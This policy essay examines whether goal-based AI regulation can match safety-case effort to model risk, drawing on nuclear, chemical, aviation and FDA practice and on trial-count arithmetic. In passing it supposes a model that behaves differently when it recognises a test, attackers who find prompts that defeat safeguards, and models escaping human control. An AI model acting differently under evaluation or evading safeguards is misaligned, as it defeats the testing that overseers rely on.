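# Proportionality of assurance effort to model risk in goal-based AI regulation

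## Goal-based regulation, safety cases and the claim of proportionality

Goal-based regulation sets an outcome, such as a tolerable level of risk, and leaves the regulated firm to choose how to reach it and to justify that choice. Rule-based regulation prescribes specific steps, tests or designs. Supporters of goal-based regulation for advanced AI argue that, because the law fixes only the outcome, a developer can do a little work to show that a harmless model is safe and much more to show that a dangerous one is. This matching of burden to risk is usually called proportionality. It is based on the model's risk, so it differs from a policy of lighter duties for small firms, although the two are easy to confuse because small firms often release small models.

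### One duty written two ways

*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a paper for the UK government's business department, uses the stock example of driving speed. It compares a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive no faster than is prudent. A driver can follow the limit by checking the speedometer, and a police officer can enforce it by checking a camera, without anyone having to ask whether 70 was safe in fog. The duty requires the driver to consider the fog when choosing a speed, and the officer to judge the driver's reasoning.

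*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the AI equivalent for frontier systems, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A rule would require developers to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before release, and a stricter rule would require them to follow a protocol set by the regulator. The corresponding goal is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A developer who runs the protocol complies with the rule, whether the model is plainly harmless, in which case the tests may have wasted money, or dangerous in a way the protocol misses. Under the goal, developers don't have to run the tests, and running them isn't enough to comply.

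Schuett and colleagues call the second approach principle-based, while other writers call it performance-based or outcome-based. Scholars disagree about whether these labels mean the same thing, but all three labels describe requirements that are less specific than rules. Pure versions are rare. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a mixed design, in which developers present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The thresholds are exact, but developers can choose how to meet them.

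Rule-based regulation can also be proportionate to risk, which complicates the case for goal-based regulation. US health agencies sort biological agents into Biosafety Levels and prescribe containment measures for each, including where a laboratory should put its sinks. Schuett and colleagues cite this as an example of rule-based regulation and note that rules and principles can both impose requirements in proportion to risk. Under a goal-based approach, however, the regulator doesn't have to define risk tiers first, because the developer and reviewer settle the depth of scrutiny case by case. This should matter most where nobody yet knows where to set the tiers.

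### What a safety case contains

If a law specifies only an outcome, somebody has to show that a given system achieves it. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. British nuclear regulation adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move from checking compliance to setting goals, on the reasoning that operators know best how to reach a goal when technology changes faster than written standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) reports that safety cases now appear in leading AI developers' safety policies and in international research agendas, and criticises how AI alignment researchers have been constructing them.

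Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an imaginary chatbot. The objective is the requirement that the system must meet. In the sketch, the risk becomes unacceptable when the chatbot's probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. No developer could observe a rate that low by testing, so the argument has to connect the test results to the objective. It does this through a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objective.

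Evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. The sketch lists an evaluation report with its test script, a report by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults), expert advice on which capabilities are dangerous, and a forecast of how much the system might improve after release. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The imaginary chatbot has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope also includes a buffer for later gains from better prompting, added software and further training. Once the system improves beyond that buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

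By convention, a reviewer assumes that a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Even the developer of a harmless model must therefore put some effort into showing that it is safe, though the effort may be small.

### The inability argument

In the simplest kind of AI safety case, an inability argument, the developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, even if it or someone using it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through an example for cyber-attacks. The developer begins with risk models, which describe how the system could lead to harm, for instance by helping an unskilled attacker break into a company's network. From each risk model the developer derives proxy tasks, which are stand-ins that a laboratory can safely test, and then specifies the test conditions. Finally, the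 developer argues that because the model failed the proxy tasks, it could not do its part in the harmful scenario, and so the cyber risk is acceptable.

Each of those steps can fail. The list of risk models may be incomplete, the proxy task may be harder than the real task, and a weak test can miss an ability the model has. Still, the method takes less work than its alternatives because the developer does not have to show that any safeguard works.

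Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer needs a different argument. Buhl and colleagues list three candidates: control measures prevent the harm, the system reliably refrains from causing it, or other AI systems have verified that it will not. When they wrote, none of these arguments had well-established methods behind it. The position had not changed much by 2025, when Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote of frontier systems, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". As risk rises, the assurance effort required may therefore stay modest for as long as an inability argument is available, then jump, possibly to a level that no developer can reach.

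### Two releases compared

Model risk is the probability and severity of harm from a model, given its capabilities and how its developer releases it. (Banks use the term differently, for losses from faulty financial models.) Assurance effort is the work a developer spends on showing that a system is safe enough, not on making it safe. In the chatbot sketch, the assistant that watches for misuse helps make the system safe, while the red-teamers' report helps show that it is safe enough. The proportionality claim is that assurance effort can scale with model risk.

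Suppose a small company trains a model to draft routine letters, and the model does worse on every dangerous task tested so far than models the public can already download. The company would naturally base its safety case on that comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes comparative arguments as central to cases about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists. The basic argument is that the new system is safe because it resembles another system that is safe.

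The company might prefer a weaker version of the argument, that even if the older model is dangerous, it is already public, so a less capable one adds no risk. That could be true, but it only supports a goal worded in terms of added risk. If the law requires the system to be safe in absolute terms, comparing it to an equally unsafe model does not obviously help. Safety cases do sometimes have comparative objectives. Buhl and colleagues mention the common one that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver. How short the company's safety case can be therefore depends partly on how the goal is worded.

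Now suppose a large laboratory releases a model to the public that outperforms all earlier ones. No accepted model is similar enough for a comparison, so the laboratory has to argue from its own tests, for each serious route to harm, and allow for what users may add later. If the model is capable of serious harm by even one route, the inability argument fails for that route and the laboratory has to defend its safeguards instead. If the laboratory publishes the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter the model on their own machines, it can no longer watch for misuse, so it can't rely on a monitoring assistant like the one in the chatbot sketch. The same model behind a closed service would have a lower model risk and probably an easier safety case.

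### Who makes the claim

Habli and colleagues, of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, state the claim most directly. They write that the more critical, novel and uncertain a system and its context are, "the more detailed the safety argument and evidence are expected to be". They also count "maintaining risk proportionality" among the long-established norms of safety-critical engineering. This is a professional expectation, not a finding that developers or regulators meet it. It also isn't quite about risk alone, because a new and poorly understood system might be quite unlikely to hurt anyone and still need a detailed safety case by the York standard.

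The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a narrower version of the proportionality claim in 2024. It wrote that the models of the time were too weak to pose some of the gravest dangers, such as permanently escaping human control, and that for such models "arguments based on capabilities evaluations suffice". Much more capable models may need different types of argument and evidence. This statement is about the kind of evidence needed, so it implies more work for more capable models only if the other kinds take more work to produce, as they seem to on present knowledge.

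The institute's researchers also call safety cases "scalable", which can sound like a claim of proportionality. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, is subtitled "A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety", but its abstract discusses demonstrating safety to decision-makers and supporting developers' published commitments, and does not mention lighter work for low-risk models. When Buhl and colleagues call safety cases "effective and scalable", they explain that the format suits a wide range of systems because it does not dictate techniques. A format with this flexibility of method can extend to more dangerous models without reducing the work required for harmless ones.

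Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the highest-risk systems, partly because a safety case often costs a developer more than showing compliance with rules, and only a handful of well-resourced developers would have to write one. Under this design, developers save effort on low-risk releases because the duty applies only above a fixed cut-off, such as an amount of training compute. The proportionality claim, however, is about models that the duty does cover. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, states a proportionality principle for developers already within its scope.

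### Five premises

Taken as an argument for goal-based regulation, the claim needs all of the following to be true.

1. Risk differs widely between models and between releases.
2. A fixed goal needs less argument and evidence where risk is lower.
3. Developers or regulators can judge risk cheaply and reliably enough to choose the depth of the safety case.
4. The saving reaches small developers and low-risk releases.
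5. Whoever chooses the depth does not systematically choose too little.

Matching assurance effort to risk makes sense only if risk varies widely. Otherwise, one standard procedure would serve everybody. Risk has to vary between releases as well as between models, because access and safeguards change what a given model can do in practice.

Simple arithmetic supports the idea that a fixed goal gets easier to meet as risk falls. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of *T* on some test, it scored *s*, and its true score might be higher by as much as *e*. The developer can rule out danger if *s* + *e* < *T*. When *s* is far below *T*, a crude test with a large *e* is good enough, and crude tests take little effort. As *s* gets closer to *T*, the developer has to put more effort into precision. But this reasoning works only if someone knows roughly how large *e* is and *T* is set correctly.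 For a novel system neither may be true, in which case a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Choosing the depth of a safety case in advance looks circular, because the safety case is meant to establish how risky the model is. The claim of proportionality therefore depends on an earlier indicator of risk that takes less work to obtain. Training compute is the popular choice. Schuett and colleagues describe it as a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk, and therefore as suitable for an initial filter.

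Even if varying the depth of safety cases saves effort, the saving could go to the wrong firms. A large laboratory with many minor releases, and staff who already know how to write a safety case, might gain more than a start-up writing its first. Decker reports that some goal-based regimes led to concerns that smaller firms were doing too much or too little to comply, often alongside a new trade in compliance consultants.

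The premise about choosing too little differs from the others in the consequences of its being wrong. If the saving never reaches small developers, the regulation is more expensive than its supporters hoped, but if developers decide how much assurance to do and tend to do too little, they will release dangerous models with thin safety cases. Schuett and colleagues, who favour starting with principles, assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply.

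## What is supposed to scale with risk

Regulators use "proportionate" to describe at least four things: the level of risk society accepts, the safeguards a firm must install, the depth of evidence the firm must produce, and the attention the regulator gives the firm. Only the depth of evidence is assurance effort. A law might match safeguards to risk and still demand the same depth of evidence from every firm, so the premise that a fixed goal needs less evidence where risk is lower has to be tested separately.

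### Four meanings of "proportionate"

All four appear in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR defines the accepted level of risk with nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower value. Risks above the upper value are unacceptable, and risks below the lower one are broadly acceptable. The operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. As evidence, inspectors look for a safety case "with rigour proportionate to the hazard". ONR gives priority to sites whose risks exceed the upper values and gives little attention to sites whose risks are below the lower ones.

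The amount of regulatory attention a site gets does not show whether its operator has complied with the law. According to the guide, a risk may be unacceptable, and get the highest level of regulatory attention, even though the operator has done everything the law requires to reduce it. A broadly acceptable risk may attract almost no attention even though the operator has yet to show that it has done enough.

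The accepted level can stay fixed while the other three vary. Suppose the law tolerates one expected death per thousand years from any AI system. A system that would cause one death per ten thousand years without safeguards already meets the limit. A system that would cause one per ten years needs safeguards that remove 99% of its risk, and its developer has to show that they work. A regulator with few staff would sensibly examine that system first. The limit is the same for both because it protects the people exposed, and a death is no less serious when the system that caused it is usually harmless. For the same reason, ONR holds all operators to one standard whatever their size or resources, and does not consider whether they can afford a safety measure.

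### Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety specialists usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

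The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real choices involve a small change in a small probability. HSE's since-withdrawn guidance on major chemical hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, valued avoiding one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, a measure that cuts the yearly chance of the 150-death explosion by 1 in 10,000 is worth about £25,000 a year.

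If the measure cost £40,000 a year, an operator could reject it under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but probably not under the gross disproportion test. ONR's guide cites factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which were about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. The operator would have to pay up to about £50,000 a year with a factor of two, and about £250,000 with a factor of ten. No court has fixed these numbers, and HSE's guidelines for inspectors say it has no formula for them. But if the factor rises with risk, the required spending rises faster than the risk.

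The test applies to safeguards. It requires the mine owner to compare risk with sacrifice and puts the burden of proof on the owner, but it doesn't specify how good the estimate of risk has to be. In the example, someone has to establish that the measure cuts the chance of an explosion by 1 in 10,000, which could take an afternoon's judgement or a year of modelling.

Regulators fill this gap with their own guidance. In its guidelines, HSE asks for more rigorous arguments where the initial risk is greater, and says that firms "should not be overburdened" where such rigour isn't warranted. (In 2025 HSE said it was reviewing these guidelines, which date from 2001, and had archived them.) The withdrawn chemical guidance goes further and treats the rigour of the risk assessment, the depth of the ALARP demonstration and the disproportion factor as separate decisions. The expected analysis moves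 from a qualitative account to partly numerical methods, and then to a full numerical assessment, as the risk approaches the intolerable limit.

The evidence for familiar hazards can be very short. An operator who adopts what HSE calls relevant good practice, meaning controls that the regulator already accepts as sufficient, rarely has to assess the risk explicitly, because others did so when they established the practice. This is probably the best support for the premise, but it depends on experience with the hazard. ONR treats good practice as only a starting point where circumstances are novel or the risk is high. Frontier AI had no established best practices for safety cases when Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, so an AI developer might have to argue from first principles about a risk that a chemical plant operator could address by citing a code.

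The British government is now trying to change several of these things at once, citing proportionality. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by a government-commissioned taskforce, found that regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. The taskforce wanted the government, not regulators, to define the tolerable level of risk, and safety cases to become working documents for operators again. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, which had proposed much the same test, the taskforce also recommended asking what is proportionate instead of what is grossly disproportionate.

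In March 2026 the UK government promised a panel on how the nuclear sector applies the existing framework for tolerable risk, a definition of "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and shorter safety cases to replace "excessively detailed" ones. The shorter safety cases don't depend on the other two reforms. An operator could halve the length of a reactor's safety case without anyone accepting a higher dose of radiation or removing a safeguard. In June, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance on safety cases. The other changes seem to be going more slowly. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that a think tank found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, with some promised clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late.

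### How many clean trials a fixed goal requires

When the evidence consists of trials, the goal determines how many a developer needs. Suppose the law tolerates an expected harm of *H* per use, and one failure causes harm *S*. Expected harm is the probability of failure multiplied by *S*, so the tolerable probability of failure is *H*/*S*.

Suppose the developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since with any higher *p* a clean run would be rarer than one in twenty. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. The developer needs this bound to be no higher than *H*/*S*, which gives

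*n* ≈ 3*S*/*H*.

If the law tolerates £1 of expected harm per use and a failure costs £1,000, the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. If a failure costs £100,000, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the developer needs about 300,000 trials. The goal is the same in both cases, but the evidence required grows in direct proportion to the severity of a failure. Raising the confidence level to 99% has a comparatively small effect, increasing the 3,000 trials to about 4,600. Allowing for one failure at 95% confidence has a similar effect, increasing them to about 4,700.

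So the premise holds here, but only for severity, because the formula doesn't include the true probability of a failure. A developer whose model almost never fails needs the same 3,000 clean trials as one whose model only just meets the limit, although the second developer has only a 5% chance of getting through them without a failure. The trials have to establish that failures are rare, so their rarity can't reduce the number of trials needed. If a model is low-risk because its failures can't do much damage, *S* is small and so is *n*. The company with the letter-drafting model needs fewer trials because it knows that the model can't do anything very harmful, which an inability argument can show.

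Comparing the model with a similar one that has a long record can also reduce the number, but the developer then has to justify the claim that the two are similar.

### Where counting trials stops working

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent real use. Both assumptions are harder to meet when testing language models. A developer can produce 3,000 test prompts by writing 30 and having software reword each one a hundred times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a prompt, the developer has in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 0.1%.

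Representative trials are even harder to achieve. Members of the public can use a chatbot for anything they like, so nobody can draw a random sample of its future uses before release. Some users will search for failures. A prompt that defeats the safeguards might turn up once in a million ordinary conversations, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day and publish it for others. The failure rate in random trials is then a poor guide to the rate in use. If a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the trials would not represent real use at all.

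Clean trials on proxy tasks support only a claim about the proxy, so the developer needs a further argument that the claim extends to the real event.

For the gravest harms, trials are impractical even if every assumption holds. The chatbot sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million per year for a 1,000-death event. *S* is therefore 1,000 and *H* is 0.0001 expected deaths per year, so *n* is 30 million trials, each a year of operation of the whole public service. Running many copies at once doesn't help much, because they share the same trained parameters and therefore the same faults. The sketch's allowance for later improvement in prompting and added software covers only one year, so the developer might have to write a new safety case before the second trial was over.

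Even a limit ten thousand times more lenient, one chance in a thousand per year, would take 3,000 years without an incident to demonstrate. No feasible amount of this kind of evidence is enough at this end of the scale, so the developer has to offer a different kind of argument. Feakins makes a similar point about aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

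One alternative is to split the claim into a separate claim about each safeguard. Suppose that one serious attacker a year tries to cause the 1,000-death event and has to get past two safeguards. If each safeguard fails in about 1 of 3,200 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in ten million attempts. The developer can support each rate with roughly 9,500 trials without a failure, or 19,000 in all instead of 30 million, with about 90% confidence that both rates hold. Nearly all of this saving depends on the failures being independent. If one trick defeats both safeguards, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 3,200, and testing each safeguard alone would never reveal it. The developer therefore has to argue for independence from how the safeguards work, and the quality of that argument matters far more than another ten thousand trials.

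McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, report that a single safety argument for a self-steering ferry's navigation needed too many claims, with too many dependencies between them, to be practical. They divided the argument into parts. Each part guarantees something, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, provided that certain assumptions hold, such as accurate predictions of where other vessels will go. An assessor can then check whether each part's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions were true, and separately whether the parts fit together.

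McGeorge and Glomsrud also decided not to set the rigour of the work by graded levels like those used in industrial software. They judged the rigour of each argument directly, arguing that technology changes too fast for past experience to validate such levels. This suits goal-based regulation, but it means nobody can look up how much evidence is enough.

### A model with thin evidence and no known danger

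Suppose a laboratory trains a model by an unusual method, runs 30 independent tests for dangerous abilities and finds none. The failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the arithmetic above. The laboratory knows of no danger, but it has hardly looked for any. How much assurance the laboratory must provide depends heavily on whether its model counts as low-risk or as a model of unknown risk.

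There is a respectable case for calling it low-risk. HSE asks firms to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, because a duty to address every conceivable hazard would be "an excessive and largely useless burden". The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a threat before the science is settled, but a UK government note confines it to cases where there is good reason to expect harm. Without that condition, thin evidence of a problem could justify almost any intervention. The government's nuclear plan similarly objects to making developers prove, in wildlife assessments, that hypothetical risks do not exist. On this view, the laboratory should provide a short safety case that reports the 30 tests and explains why nobody expects harm, and a regulator who wants more should have to give a reason.

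The case for "unknown" starts from the convention that a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued that it is safe. The UK government, in its principles for managing risks to the public, commits to not treating a lack of evidence alone as proof that a threat is present or absent. McGeorge and Glomsrud go further and treat uncertainty about whether a system's guarantees hold as the source of risk.

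Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and that if it does, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the 1,000-death event. The overall probability is 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit in the chatbot sketch, even though the model is 99% likely to be harmless. On this view, the laboratory must investigate enough to lower the 1% before it can claim lighter treatment.

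The second answer seems better for frontier models and the first for most others. The difference is how much anyone knows about the worst the model could do, and a count of known dangers is a poor guide to that. The letter-drafting model may have had only 30 tests, but if it does worse on dangerous tasks than many models with long public records, there are good grounds for a small *S*. The unusually trained model has no comparable models with such records, so its developer has to assume the largest harm that nobody has yet ruled out. The developer still wouldn't need 30 million trials, or the full safety case required for a model with a known dangerous ability. The most useful evidence would be a capability test strong enough to rule out the worst harms, since ruling out each one lowers *S* and reduces everything else the developer has to show.

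## How other industries match evidence to risk

Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and reactors usually know roughly how bad the worst failure could be before they assess a particular design. They use that knowledge to sort products into grades, and each grade requires a certain amount or kind of evidence.

### Aviation software

Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. Before they apply it, engineers assess the whole aircraft system and work out what would happen if each function failed. The worst outcome sets the software's level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes the standard as a set of objectives, with detailed guidelines on how to meet them and what data to produce. The level determines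 how many objectives apply, and how many of them need a check by someone independent of the developer. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, gives these figures:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

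The number of objectives is a poor guide to effort. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one of the two requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests to meet that objective, but only two if the developer just has to produce each outcome once.

The biggest drop is between Levels C and D. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give one reason in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*. At Levels A to C, the developer writes high-level requirements for what the software should do, then more detailed low-level ones, and checks the program against both. At Level D, the developer can skip the low-level requirements and argue directly that the program meets the high-level ones. This takes less work, but the larger step in reasoning gives less confidence.

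The level depends on how severe a failure would be, not on how likely the designers think it is. As with clean trials, designers who expect failures to be rare still have to do just as much work to show that they are rare.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, also takes into account how often the danger arises. Suppose pressure in a chemical reactor would burst the vessel once every ten years without a shutdown system, and the operator can tolerate a burst only once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 500 times it is needed.

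The standard divides such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers failure rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The shutdown system therefore needs SIL 2. If the pressure rose dangerously only once a century, a failure rate of 1 in 50 would be enough, and the system would need only SIL 1. Systems that work continuously have separate targets, in failures per hour.

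Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of similar valves. They have no comparable records for newly written software, so the standard lists development techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. It makes no recommendation about formal proof (a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification) at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

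This assumes that software written with the techniques for SIL 3 will fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators make a similar assumption. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they treat Level A as suitable where the probability of failure must be as low as one in a billion, usually per hour of operation, and Level D as sufficient for one in a thousand. Nobody derived this millionfold difference from the number of objectives, which is 71 for Level A and 26 for Level D.

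### Chemical sites and nuclear plants

EU and UK law on major chemical hazards sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Sites above a lower cut-off must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and have a written prevention policy. Sites above an upper cut-off must also produce a safety report demonstrating that those measures are in place. Both tiers have the same duty to prevent accidents, but upper-tier operators must provide more evidence that they are meeting it.

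The lower and upper cut-offs are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for ammonia. An operator who holds both divides each quantity by its cut-off and adds the results. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia has 15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1 times the upper limit for toxic substances, so it needs a full report, although neither chemical would require one alone. An inspector can check this from the stock records without reading a risk assessment. But quantity is only a rough proxy for risk, since it doesn't reflect whether the site is next to a school.

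Nuclear operators always need a safety case, so ONR's inspectors have to judge its depth. Under ONR's assessment principles, they look first at what a fault would do if the safeguards failed. A fault inside the plant generally needs particularly cautious analysis unless it would occur less than about once in 100,000 years or would cause only a small radiation dose even without protection. Operators also class equipment from 1 to 3 by its importance to safety, which determines how demanding its design and testing standards are.

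Judging how serious a fault would be without counting its safeguards prevents a circular argument. Otherwise, an operator could say that a filter makes a release of radiation harmless, and that the filter needs little scrutiny because the release is harmless. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting a misuse filter when it rates its model as low-risk, then testing the filter lightly because of that rating.

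### AI models in drug applications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a method for grading AI itself in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs or for office work that doesn't affect patients or the reliability of studies.

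The company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it, which FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses model risk, plans how to show that the model's output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. FDA uses "model risk" to mean the risk that the output leads to a harmful wrong decision in that context, so the same model can be high-risk in one study and low-risk in another.

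Model risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else determines who stays, and the consequence of an error is high because someone could have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high, and the company should provide correspondingly strong evidence, such as detailed information about the training data and strict performance criteria on separate test data.

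In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. An error could still lead to a wrong dose, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch before release, so the model has less influence and the model risk is lower. A company whose evidence turns out to be too weak can test the model more rigorously or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. In the hospital example, a doctor could review each decision to send someone home, although this would help only if the doctor sometimes disagreed with the model.

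The draft guidance doesn't list the tests for each level of risk. FDA says only that the rigour of the work should match the risk, and encourages companies to discuss their plans early. This makes it the closest of these schemes to goal-based regulation, but there is little experience of it as a finished policy, and a government database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

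### Weakening an argument without breaking it

If a less critical system needs less evidence, its developer has to decide what to leave out. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's (2020) method for writing and judging safety cases, allows the developer to make a weaker claim, or to support a claim with less evidence or evidence of lower quality. The developer can also treat minor objections as settled more readily, but can't simply delete a claim that the conclusion depends on.

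For example, a company might argue that its letter-drafting model can't help with cyber-attacks because the model failed a set of tests for that ability. The argument depends on the tests being good enough and on the tested model being the one the company releases. The company could run fewer tests and accept less confidence in the conclusion, but it would still have to claim that it tested the right model, because otherwise the results don't support the conclusion at all.

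Sometimes a claim becomes unnecessary. If a developer replaces an automated code checker with human inspection, the safety case no longer has to show that the checker works, but it must show that the inspectors are good at finding faults.

The 2020 paper also recommends keeping confidence roughly even across the claims. If a conclusion needs five independent claims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying them gives about 95% confidence in the conclusion. Lowering all five to 95% reduces that to about 77%, while lowering just one to 60% reduces it to about 58%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this calculation for general use, because it gives very low figures for long arguments whatever their structure. For low-risk systems, they still require sound logic but allow lower thresholds for evidence.

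Their 2025 report includes a formula that helps to explain why lower confidence can be acceptable:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

*R* is the overall risk, *P* is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is correct and *R*₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the law tolerates £1,000 of expected harm a year, and *R*₁ is close to zero. If *R*₂ is £10,000 a year, 90% confidence in the argument is enough. If *R*₂ is £10 million a year, the developer needs 99.99%. The developer of the less harmful system can therefore stop gathering evidence much earlier, if somebody knows *R*₂.

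Deciding how confident to be in a particular safety case is harder. NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this result by rejecting arguments with unsound logic before calculating confidence. But *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to AI, notes their earlier warning that the absolute figures for high-level claims mean little. The figures can help a developer compare two versions of an argument, but a regulator couldn't safely use 95% as a pass mark.

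### Whether higher levels mean fewer failures

Evidence that stricter grades produce safer software is thin. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reviewed the previous version of the aviation standard 22 years after its publication. It found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, or on how the five levels differed. The closest evidence was a 2003 article by Andy German about searching aircraft code for faults without running it, which found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Levels A and B.

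This isn't strong evidence against grading, because Levels A and B share nearly all their objectives and many anomalies in code are harmless. Comparing either level with Level D would be a better test. Daniels proposed such an experiment: one team would check a piece of existing software to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. This would show how many more defects the extra work finds, but not how many of them would have caused an accident.

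Aviation's safety record is some evidence for the standard, but it doesn't show which parts of the standard matter. When Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no investigation had attributed the loss of a passenger jet to software failure. Daniels quotes Rushby's view that the standard seems effective, perhaps partly because of the industry's experience, caution and safety culture. Pilots also helped, as when a sensor unit failed on a Boeing 777 and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

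The record is also too short to confirm the target for Level A. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, by the rule used earlier for clean trials. If all 22,000 jets ran identical software for 3,000 hours a year, they would need about 45 years to accumulate those hours.

More rigorous checking can also miss the cause of an accident. In a collection of incidents that Daniels cites, the software had usually done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had rated unintended activation of this software in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that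 pilots would respond correctly. Grading can't direct effort to the right place if the initial severity rating is wrong.

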